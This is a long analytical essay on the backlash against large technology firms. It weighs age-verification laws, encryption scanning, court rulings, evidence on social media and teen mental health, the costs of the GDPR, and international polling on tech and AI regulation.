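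The number of adults who face a check also depends partly on the law's design. *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* (Scott, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the EU proposal under which existing accounts get "proportionate checks rather than blanket age verification". That is sensible, since an account from 2009 does not belong to an eleven-year-old. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, whoever sets up a phone enters the user's age, and the phone passes an age bracket to apps, so nobody uploads a document. EDRi calls the law promising but says it needs work, while EFF opposes all mandatory age verification. The person setting up the phone can lie, however, and any check that is harder to fool has to collect more information about the user.

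### Scanning private messages

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so WhatsApp cannot read the encrypted messages it carries. Police forces complain that this hides child abuse and terrorism, and they have asked for either a spare key or software that inspects messages on the phone before they are encrypted.

Inspection software turns each picture into a short fingerprint and reports the user if it matches the fingerprint of a known abuse image. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for such images. Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a similar power, although ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would not use it until the technology was ready.

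Some scanning software checks the pictures on a phone against a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The main objection is that a government could search for other pictures, such as a banned protest poster, just by adding their fingerprints to the list. The phone's owner couldn't tell, because a fingerprint does not reveal the picture it was made from. Apple announced a scanning system of this type in 2021 and abandoned it the next year, after security researchers and civil-liberties groups had raised this objection.

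When companies build a way for governments to access private communications, intruders can use it too. In 2024 American officials discovered that hackers linked to China had entered the systems that phone companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps.

The argument against weakening encryption is the strongest part of the civil-liberties case because it doesn't depend on predicting what future governments will do. A deliberate weakness makes users less secure as soon as a company installs it. If companies refuse to install one, police can still seize phones, go undercover and act on reports from people who receive illegal images, but they will miss some abusers whom scanning would have caught.

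### Pressure without a law

An official who wants a post removed may not need the legal power to order it. Platforms depend on governments for contracts and merger approvals and want to avoid conflict with them, so a phone call can be enough. The user may never learn of the call, and there is no statute to challenge in court.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about officials pressing private companies to suppress speech. In one, *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it after a school shooting. The NRA said she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped serving gun groups. The ACLU represented the NRA, though it disagrees with the group about guns. All nine justices agreed that an official may criticize a group but may not threaten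 companies into punishing its speech, and they let the case proceed. A lower court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue. The platforms had their own rules against such posts and had enforced some of those rules before officials contacted them. The plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government or show that more were likely.

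Government coercion is unconstitutional, but a user whose post disappears will struggle to prove that officials coerced the platform. Both cases concerned Democratic officials, but in October 2025 Trump's attorney general demanded that Apple remove an app for reporting immigration agents' locations, and Apple complied.

A ban on all contact between officials and platforms would go too far, because an election office should be able to tell Facebook that a post gives the wrong polling date. It would be better to publish every request officials make to platforms, so that users could see whether an official had asked for a removal and judges could examine what the official had said.

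### Powers that outlast their purpose

Civil-liberties groups use the term "function creep" for the spread of a power beyond its original purpose. EDRi thinks this has already begun with age checks. European politicians first wanted them for pornography, alcohol and gambling, then for social media and chatbots, and the discussion now extends to WhatsApp. Belgium is considering a system in which people would give social media companies their legal identity as well as their age, and Austria is considering the same for video platforms. EDRi also worries that governments might later restrict access to information, such as educational material for LGBTQ readers in Hungary or information about abortion in Poland.

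This slippery-slope argument has a mechanism behind it, which many such arguments lack. Building a national age-check system takes years and a public debate, but once the system is on every phone, extending it to another kind of website may take a single amendment. That amendment would still need political support. Hungary restricted LGBTQ material for minors by law in 2021 without an age-check app. Such an app would have made the restriction easier to enforce, a concern that is narrower than EDRi's but more plausible.

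### How American courts treat these laws

American judges first decide how strictly to review a law, and that decision often settles the case. They normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must then have a compelling reason for the law and must restrict no more speech than necessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, an important reason is enough, provided the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

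Until 2025, courts mostly sided with the companies. NetChoice had challenged at least eight state laws on children's use of the internet, and judges had blocked nearly all of them. But in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. According to the National Law Review, the six justices in the majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to this material, so the state may keep it from them, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The majority therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas called showing proof of age a "modest burden". In a dissent quoted by SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the law impeded adults' access to speech they had a right to see, because of its content, and so required strict scrutiny.

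EFF (2026) stresses that *Paxton* does not approve age gates on speech that is lawful for both minors and adults. Most Instagram content fits that description, so EFF predicted that courts would keep striking down age limits for social media. Some have, including federal trial judges in Louisiana and, in June 2026, Nebraska. But appeals courts have recently been siding with the states.

In October 2026 three judges of the Eleventh Circuit unanimously let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (Free Speech Center, 2026) reports that they thought the law was probably content-neutral, because it selects platforms by their recommendation algorithms, addictive features and heavy use by children. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and expected the law to survive it. In the Ohio case, two of the three judges rejected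 NetChoice's challenge, in separate opinions. According to internetcases, the court treated the law as content-based but upheld it even under strict scrutiny. It also held that NetChoice could not speak for children, because its members profit from keeping them online. Calvert (2026) calls for the decision to be overturned in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, and NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to overturn it.

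Other states have won mainly on procedure. NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law, before the state has enforced it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about the Texas moderation law and a similar one in Florida, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder. The challenger must address everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones.

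That is a lot of work, and NetChoice has not always done it. When it challenged Georgia's rule that children under 16 need a parent's consent, it named nine affected sites but never fully listed which of its members the law covered. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against it for that reason, in an opinion that Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes at length. In March, the Ninth Circuit had similarly declined to block California's age-estimation rule "on the record before us".

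The Georgia judges did not declare the law constitutional, and the companies can return with better evidence, but the state can enforce the law in the meantime. In *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*, Mullin (2026) warns on EFF's behalf that adults in Florida and Georgia will face demands to prove their age on services they already use. The Supreme Court has also twice let states go ahead with age checks, in Mississippi for social media in August 2025 and in Texas for app stores in July 2026.

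Delay can also hurt the states. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, report that the Florida moderation law at issue in *Moody* is still awaiting trial, five years after Judge Robert Hinkle first found it unconstitutional. Hinkle now calls the law "literally impossible" to obey.

Overall, US judges have been more willing to uphold rules about who may open an account than rules about what users may see. As a result, the argument about collateral censorship is fairly strong in US courts, while the argument about anonymity is weaker than it was two years ago.

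### The European test

European courts put less weight on categories of speech than American courts do, and instead apply a proportionality test. They ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the loss of freedom. This test does not always protect speech more than American law does, since it allows governments to punish hate speech that the First Amendment protects.

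In August 2026, France's highest constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down a ban on social media for children under 15. Left-wing members of parliament had referred the law to the court before it took effect. In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the judges accepted that protecting children from addiction, harassment and pornography could justify limits on access. They rejected the ban because it covered almost any service where users meet and share things, including some whose risks nobody had established, and because parents could not lift it for a particular child. They also noted that adults would have to prove their age, and that parliament had provided no safeguards for their privacy.

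The French law failed because it covered too much, while Georgia's survived partly because NetChoice had not shown how much it covered. Florida's law might do better under the French test, since it applies only to platforms with addictive features, but like the French law, it gives parents no say over children under 14.

The French ruling mostly identifies problems that a revised law could fix, and President Emmanuel Macron has promised to rework the law. Under the leaked EU draft, parents would run accounts for younger children and open them for 13- and 14-year-olds, which meets one of the French objections. Annabelle Richard, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action*, doubts that the decision will deter Brussels. An EU law would still be subject to the EU's charter of rights and to review by its court.

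### What the groups would do instead

EFF's main proposal is a strong federal privacy law. Platforms use records of people's behavior to select content that will keep them scrolling and to target advertisements. A law that stopped companies from collecting more data than a service needs would protect children along with everyone else, without requiring platforms to find out which users are children.

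Many of these groups also favor interoperability, which means making a platform exchange messages and posts with its rivals, as email providers do. The students who stay on TikTok because their friends are there could then leave and keep in touch. But a careless interoperability rule would require platforms to share data the way Facebook did when it let an outside app collect information about people's friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica got its data.

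EDRi objects that von der Leyen's age limit only delays the harm, and wants to change the platforms' business model instead. Simeon de Brouwer, its policy adviser, told ABC News that platforms will target young people "as soon as they're a day older than the threshold". EDRi's *Age verification gains traction* says that social media companies promised the Commission safer design in 2009 and then did little, and that an age gate would give them another excuse. EDRi would rather see addictive design restricted for users of all ages and the DSA properly enforced. It compares the internet to cycling, where governments set no minimum age but build safer roads and encourage helmets. Governments do set a minimum age for driving, however, and people disagree about whether using TikTok is more like cycling or driving.

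Many child-safety campaigners share this view. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Statement to the President of the EC on Child Online Safety* (2026), signed by more than 170 organizations and experts in children's rights, mental health and digital rights, urged von der Leyen to avoid a blanket ban. It called for compulsory risk assessments and for pre-certification of services that children use, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). An American free-speech lawyer would call pre-certification a license to publish. Opponents of age checks agree mainly on what they oppose, and some of their alternatives would give regulators more power than age checks would.

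### Companies already censor and surveil

Supporters of regulation reply that companies are already doing what civil-liberties groups fear from governments. Platforms delete lawful posts every day under rules nobody voted for. The lead opinion in the Ohio case cites Facebook's terms of service, which let Meta show a user's name and picture beside advertisements. It also quotes Facebook's Sean Parker, who said the designers of social media knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology".

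This argument is strong against NetChoice, whose members already study their users for profit and can hardly call it intolerable to estimate those users' ages for safety. It is weaker against EFF, which objects to both age estimation and profiling for profit. Company surveillance also extends government surveillance, because police can demand whatever records a company keeps.

The second part of the reply is that doing nothing also harms people. Eurochild (2026), a European network of children's rights groups, argues that society already accepts age limits on risky activities without proof that every child comes to harm. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September, "We do not have to accept addictive features." Congress has been debating a federal privacy law for years, and if American states wait for one, children will go on using the platforms as they are.

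Europe has had a strong privacy law since 2018, but EDRi still describes the same business model and the same harms, and blames poor enforcement. If EDRi is right, the civil-liberties remedy also needs a powerful regulator.

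## The case that the backlash is exaggerated, misdirected or costly

Civil-liberties groups and campaigners for regulation disagree about remedies, but both think the largest technology firms have done serious damage. A looser collection of investors, trade groups, economists and psychologists doubts this, or doubts that the public cares as much as politicians suppose. Some blame the press for the hostility, some dispute the research on social media and teenagers, and some estimate what regulation has cost. Several have a financial interest in the debate, though the academic psychologists and economists mostly do not.

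### Did the press start it?

In *The Techlash That Never Happened*, the investor Erik Torenberg argues that ordinary Americans never turned on technology firms. He writes that people on the street will say they like using Uber, Amazon and Facebook, and he cites polls in which technology ranks among the better-liked industries and few voters want presidential candidates to criticize it. In his account, it was journalists who changed their minds. The average tone of New York Times articles mentioning Facebook began to grow more negative in about 2013. Torenberg thinks newspapers resented a rival for advertising, but that lost status and politics mattered more. The political motive arose because Facebook had seemed to help Barack Obama and then Donald Trump.

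His point about advertising rests on a wrong date. He writes that Facebook's revenue overtook newspapers' advertising revenue in 2013, just as the coverage became more negative. Facebook took in about $8 billion that year, while American newspapers still sold more than $20 billion of advertising.

*The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (Weiss-Blatt, 2021) gives better evidence that the coverage changed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had worked in technology public relations and then as a technology journalist, used monitoring software to find when coverage peaked across 253,462 articles and blog posts about technology companies. She also analyzed 130 company statements and interviewed 13 journalists and five public relations professionals. Before 2017, a company's biggest stories of the year were usually product launches or business news. Reporters also covered privacy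 failures, but those stories got much less attention. In 2017, scandals became the biggest stories.

She attributes part of the change to pack journalism, in which reporters watch The New York Times and a few other prestigious papers and then cover the same story from the same angle. In a 2021 ITIF podcast, *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash*, she said that any bias in the media was "pro-conflict". Her host, ITIF president Rob Atkinson, complained that reporters had called facial recognition biased even though, by his account, a US government laboratory had tested about a hundred systems and found about ten with no racial or gender bias. He is right that a police force should know about those ten, but it would also have been accurate to report that most of the systems were biased.

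Weiss-Blatt doesn't say that journalists invented the scandals. She had begun her research fellowship planning to study why technology reporters were too soft. She also blames the companies, which answered very different scandals with nearly the same statement: they had meant well, bad actors had abused the product, they were sorry, and they had more work to do. Critics took these statements as excuses, and the apologies made things worse.

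Her work better explains why the hostility rose so fast in 2017 than why it lasted. The Niskanen Center answers Torenberg with a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which nearly 80% of Americans said social media companies had too much power. Newspapers may have persuaded some of them. But Torenberg also reports that technology executives, tired of the press, began "going direct" to the public through their own outlets. They have had years to tell their side, yet the hostility has spread to AI. The Scholar's Stage's *Uber Is a Poor Replacement for Utopia* offers a simpler explanation for the public's change of mind, that by 2016 the industry mattered far more to people's lives than it had a decade earlier.

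The industry's best-known investors still prefer the older explanation. *New Media, Podcasts, Politics & the Collapse of Trust* (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) dates the break between technology and the press to 2017. Torenberg is now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is one of the main funders of the super PAC Leading the Future.

Weiss-Blatt (2026) extends her criticism to AI in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, attacking a documentary that let a journalist warn of people running out of drinking water because of data centers. The journalist had already corrected a water figure in her own book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. In Maricopa County, Arizona, data centers used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison is a fair response to claims about whole regions, but it doesn't address the concerns of a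 rancher whose own well is low.

Trump has gone further and called the AI backlash a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, contrasts this claim with polling from the same week in September, in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centers. That level of Republican opposition makes the claim implausible.

### Using a product and wishing it away

Torenberg's argument that people like technology firms relies heavily on people's use of the products. A chapter by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, summarized by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) in *World Happiness Report 2026*, collects three findings that weaken the inference from use to liking. People will pay very little to use social media but demand a good deal of money to stop. People paid to leave Facebook for a month were happier without it, but still wanted a significant sum to stay away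 for another month. In the experiment on American students that found a collective trap, many users would have paid to remove TikTok from their whole campus.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that deactivating Facebook improved users' well-being only modestly. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of adult users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. This group's well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who stayed. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so most people would barely notice a change of 0.09. Such results show that using a product is weak evidence of approving of it. They don't show that users are miserable, and they are little guide to how people feel about Amazon or Google Maps.

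### Anti-Trump or anti-technology?

After the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, Adam Kovacevich told Ars Technica, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" (quoted in Landymore (2026), *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*). Kovacevich, a former Google executive, runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group formed with backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. He pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centers had won more often than those who supported them.

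Even some of the industry's opponents accept part of this argument. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, writes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party were reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway, though not such a large one. The Associated Press reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

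Kovacevich's statistic is a poor guide to what voters wanted, because candidates choose their positions to suit their states. A Democrat who opposed a ban might win easily because the state is safe, while one who supported a ban might lose a close race for other reasons. His argument is stronger about bans than about regulation in general. Of 34 winning candidates for governor tracked by the research project Data Center Watch, 12 supported bans or moratoriums, but 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions of some kind. Voters also rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, which didn't involve a choice between candidates.

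Chamber of Progress has also read elections differently when the results suited it. According to Pluribus News' *Big Tech friends, foes trumpet vastly different election takeaways* (2025), the group hailed the Democratic victories in the November 2025 governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia as evidence of the power of "tech optimism". That is hard to reconcile with treating the bigger Democratic win in 2026 as a verdict only on Trump.

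### How much does social media harm teenagers?

Jonathan Haidt's claim about phones and teenage depression has done more than any other to persuade governments to set age limits. The editors of the World Happiness Report invited Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch to restate their case and published it alongside other researchers' work.

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse. The first, which they call the product safety question, is whether social media is reasonably safe for children. They answer no, citing surveys, the companies' own documents, correlational studies and experiments, along with direct harms such as bullying and sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures). The second, the historical trends question, is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in mental illness in many Western countries. They answer yes. Critics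 rarely deny the bullying or the blackmail, so they mostly dispute the claims about depression and the historical trend.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in Nature in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had searched for the large effects he describes and found no effects, small effects or mixed ones. She argued that where heavy use and depression occur together, the depression may have come first.

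One of the most cited studies on her side is *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford. They used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Researchers can measure screen use and well-being in many reasonable ways, and a careless or biased researcher can pick the combination that gives the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of combinations and reported the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, which the 2025 review *Connected but at Risk* calls a trivially small average association.

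Other researchers get larger numbers. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, about 4%. Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Their 2019 figure covers all digital technology, including television, and Haidt has long objected that this dilutes the effect of social media on girls. The meta-analysis covers risky kinds of social media use, and its results varied so much between studies that the average means little.

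Whether such numbers are trivial depends partly on how many people they apply to. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 teenagers have symptoms bad enough to count as clinical depression, symptoms follow a bell curve, and the correlation is entirely causal. If every teenager's use then rose by one standard deviation, the 100 would become about 111 with a correlation of 0.06, or about 140 with one of 0.2. No single teenager's mood would change much, but across a country even the smaller increase would mean many more depressed teenagers. Welsey-Smith and Fleming (2025) reason roughly this way in *Social media in children and young people*, and they want precautionary rules without waiting for proof of causation.

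But a correlation need not be causal, and there is less evidence of causation. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* reports on 479 adolescents who kept diaries for up to 100 days. For 60% of them, social media had mostly or only negative effects on their well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Following the same teenagers from day to day rules out the possibility that unhappy people use social media more. It can't fully rule out that teenagers use it more when they are having a bad day, and the 60% figure doesn't show how large the negative effects were.

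Researchers usually use experiments to settle whether social media use harms mental health or poor mental health leads to more use. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he included experiments lasting a few days or less, when people who give up a habit may feel worse before they feel better. They also say that taking one girl off Instagram while her friends stay on it can make her lonely, so the result reflects that loneliness as much as any relief from quitting.

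*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) avoids that second problem by studying Facebook's early growth, when the site opened to one American college at a time and nearly everyone on campus joined. It compares students' health surveys before and after Facebook arrived with those at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is good causal evidence of a small harm, but the students were adults and the Facebook of 2004 to 2006 was very different from TikTok.

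Haidt's account of the historical trend is weaker. If social media were the main cause, youth happiness should have fallen wherever teenagers took it up. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), under-25s are happier than they were in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries, but in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, young people's rating of their own lives fell by an average of 0.86 points out of 10. Helliwell and colleagues say that patterns of use are similar everywhere, but the link with unhappiness is stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Something else about those countries must matter too. A sense of belonging at school, for instance, made about four times as much difference to British and Irish girls' life satisfaction as social media did.

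The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) still concludes that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, which seems about right. It finds that girls in Western Europe who spend more than seven hours a day on social media rate their lives almost a full point lower than those who spend less than one. Teenagers who use it for under an hour a day give the highest ratings, above those who don't use it at all. These are also correlations, but they are more consistent with limiting heavy use than with a ban.

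The public rarely hears about this uncertainty. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a 2025 review of British newspaper articles, found that the coverage consistently emphasized harm and mostly left out the details of the research it cited, which gives some support to the complaint about the press. Scientific bodies do not always do better. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

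### What Europe's privacy law cost

Voters notice when a platform leaks their data, but not when regulation discourages a developer from building an app. The best evidence of these unseen losses comes from economists who have tried to count them since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that vanished had few users, so the more serious loss is probably the new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which of them will be a hit. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the loss of new apps cut the value people get from apps by about a third in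 the long run. That estimate depends on the model and leaves out the value of the added privacy. The study also had no comparable app store unaffected by the GDPR to use as a comparison.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares European start-ups with American ones before and after the law took effect. The number of European deals fell by roughly a quarter relative to the American number. Investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the new rules, and because the study covers only the short run, it doesn't show whether investment later recovered.

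The GDPR, which people welcomed as a check on Google and Facebook, briefly strengthened both companies. Websites hire outside suppliers to place advertisements, measure traffic and so on. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked these suppliers on more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had worn off by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers.

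Defenders of the law can point out that these studies measure its drawbacks and not its benefits. The law was meant to make websites send their visitors' data to fewer companies. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that the number of people a tracking company could observe on travel websites fell by about 12.5%, which suggests that a fair number of Europeans used their new right to refuse tracking.

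The costs also depend on how a law is written. The GDPR applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google, whereas the Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, and the Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers. The GDPR results therefore can't be assumed to apply to those laws. They are more relevant to the strong federal privacy law that the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants for the United States, which could burden small developers in the same way unless Congress exempted them.

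### Answering anger with benefits

In *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (July 2026), the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, describes moratoriums on data centers as blunt measures that satisfy voters for a while but give other countries the advantage. It compares them to the retreat from nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and blames that retreat for decades of higher emissions.

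The institute wants governments to make AI visibly useful, starting with a few narrow improvements to services that people use often and then using the goodwill to pursue deeper reforms. It also wants independent testing of AI systems, help for workers who lose their jobs, and wider use of digital identity, which would alarm the civil-liberties groups. In its polling, 45% of adults in Britain see AI as more of a risk to society and 16% see it as more of an opportunity. By contrast, it reports that 76% of people in India and 79% in Nigeria trust AI, which it attributes to those countries presenting AI as a chance for growth.

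The institute's largest known donor is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which builds data centers for AI. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, he had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. The institute says it remains intellectually independent. Its commentary against data center moratoriums doesn't mention Ellison. The argument may be right regardless of who funds it, but readers would want to know about his donations.

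The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because high costs also stalled reactors. The institute cites the limits on new data center connections around Dublin as an example of reactive policy, but those limits responded to the grid operator's concern about electricity shortages. Data centers were using more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity by 2023.

Trying to win people over through benefits also has a larger problem. Hostility grew while people were enjoying search engines, free video calls and maps on their phones, which were about as visible as benefits can be. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), said that the past two decades of technology have left many Americans doubting they will be among AI's winners. Better public services might change some of their minds, but would not give anyone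 more say over what the companies build or where they build it.

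## What voters in different countries want, and how much they care

People can cite sound polls both for and against the existence of a techlash because the polls measure different things. Surveys need separate questions about dislike of the firms, support for rules, and salience (how much an issue affects how people vote). Someone may dislike Meta but see no need for new laws against it and vote on the price of food, while someone else may enjoy Instagram and still want it regulated. In most rich countries, many people dislike the firms and even more support rules, but very few name technology as their main concern.

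### Dislike of the firms

In 2020 the polling company Gallup began asking Americans how much confidence they had in large technology companies, and 32% answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot". By June 2026 only 20% did, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The share with very little confidence or none rose from 32% to 41% in one year, and no other institution in the survey had a comparable increase.

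A confidence level of 20% is not unusual for an American institution. Gallup (2026) puts newspapers and big business at 17% and Congress at 9%. Some of the fall since 2020 also reflects a wider pattern, in which confidence in several institutions rose early in the pandemic and then dropped. But the average for the 14 institutions Gallup has tracked longest was 27% in 2022 and is 27% now, while confidence in technology companies has fallen to a new low.

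In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively, one point behind farming. Four years earlier, Gallup (2021) found the computer industry at a record low of 51% and the internet industry at 35%, down 14 points in a year. The computer industry became more popular while confidence in the large technology companies was falling, which suggests that people aren't simply turning against technology.

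They also like particular brands. MadTechMag's *YouGov Releases Best Brand Rankings 2026* (2026) lists Amazon as the best-rated brand in the United States, ahead of Band-Aid, and YouTube as ninth. Torenberg was right that Americans enjoy these products. But in another YouGov survey, 71% of about 1,200 adults said the largest technology companies had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association, whose founders include Google competitors Yelp and Proton, commissioned that survey. Still, the result is in line with the Pew Research Center's earlier finding about social media companies.

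Comparisons between countries are rougher. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveys trust in institutions every year. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide but rose in China. The American figure is about 30 points below the Chinese one. Jones attributes the Chinese result partly to state control of the press, and people in China may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

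The gap between rich and developing countries is older than the anger about AI. Edelman's respondents trusted technology more than any other sector in 20 of 22 countries in 2016, but in only 11 by January 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tech leads all sectors on trust, but will it last?* (2022). Trust in technology had dropped by 24 points in a decade in the United States but had held up in India and China.

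In Europe, it is hard to separate dislike of large technology firms from dislike of foreign companies. Edelman (2026) asked about companies of every kind and found that 63% of Germans trusted those with headquarters in Germany, while an average of 34% trusted those from other countries. *EU survey finds deep distrust of US and Chinese tech firms* (Gülen, 2026) reports on a Politico survey of 6,698 people in the EU, about 84% of whom doubted that American technology firms could be trusted with their personal data. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the Europeans in a YouGov poll liked the idea of replacing American services with European ones, though they disagreed about whether it was realistic. Some of this hostility would disappear if the firms were European, so not all of it is part of the techlash.

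In the summer of 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that 50% of French respondents, 48% of Germans and 55% of Spaniards thought Big Tech was more powerful than the EU. No more than 15% in any of the three countries thought it was less powerful.

### Support for rules

The widest recent survey on regulation in Western countries, a YouGov paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, covered nearly 25,000 people in 12 countries, most of them interviewed in late 2025. One question offered a choice between effective regulation of AI, even if it slowed the technology down, and free development with less regulation. In Britain 78% chose regulation and 8% free development, compared with 71% and 14% in the United States. Support for regulation was lowest in Romania, where 55% chose it and 20% chose free development. Liking AI didn't make much difference, since 73% chose regulation in Spain, one of the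 most enthusiastic countries.

The wording favored regulation, because few people will oppose "effective" regulation and someone who rarely uses a chatbot may not see a slower AI industry as a loss. English and colleagues tested a more concrete trade-off when they asked people outside the United States whether their governments should enforce rules on Big Tech at the risk of annoying Donald Trump. Britons said yes by 75% to 9%, the French by 53% to 17% and Romanians by 43% to 29%. But as the researchers acknowledge, Trump is unpopular in these countries, and some respondents probably liked the idea of annoying him.

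Support is weaker for some specific measures. Europeans were evenly divided in July 2026 over an EU tax on the largest technology firms, according to *Four in ten Europeans oppose the EU tax* (Torbidoni, 2026). Support was highest in Italy, at 46%. But a 2025 poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech found about twice as many people in favour of breaking up the companies as against it in France, Germany and Spain. People may like the idea of punishing the firms but suspect that a tax would raise their own bills.

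Many Americans evidently want AI to be regulated but don't trust the government to do it well. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 Americans and found that 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, while 59% distrusted the companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

### An experiment on the kind of AI rules people want

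Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to choose between packages, whereas in an ordinary poll they could have asked for safety, innovation and low prices all at once.

Each person saw two invented proposals for regulating AI, side by side. A proposal had three features, and a computer chose each at random:

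- its purpose was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- its authors were either government authorities or technology firms
- it applied either nationally or internationally

A respondent might, for example, have to choose between a safety rule written by technology firms and an innovation rule written by a government. Respondents picked one and rated both on a seven-point scale. They did this for nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features were assigned at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments. If people chose safety proposals more often, they must have done so because of the focus on safety.

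People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That was about four times the gap between proposals written by governments and by firms, or between international and national rules. The 12 points slightly understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time and innovation 40%. The same calculation for author and level of government gives about 53% to 47%, so most people were willing to give up their preference on either one for something else they wanted.

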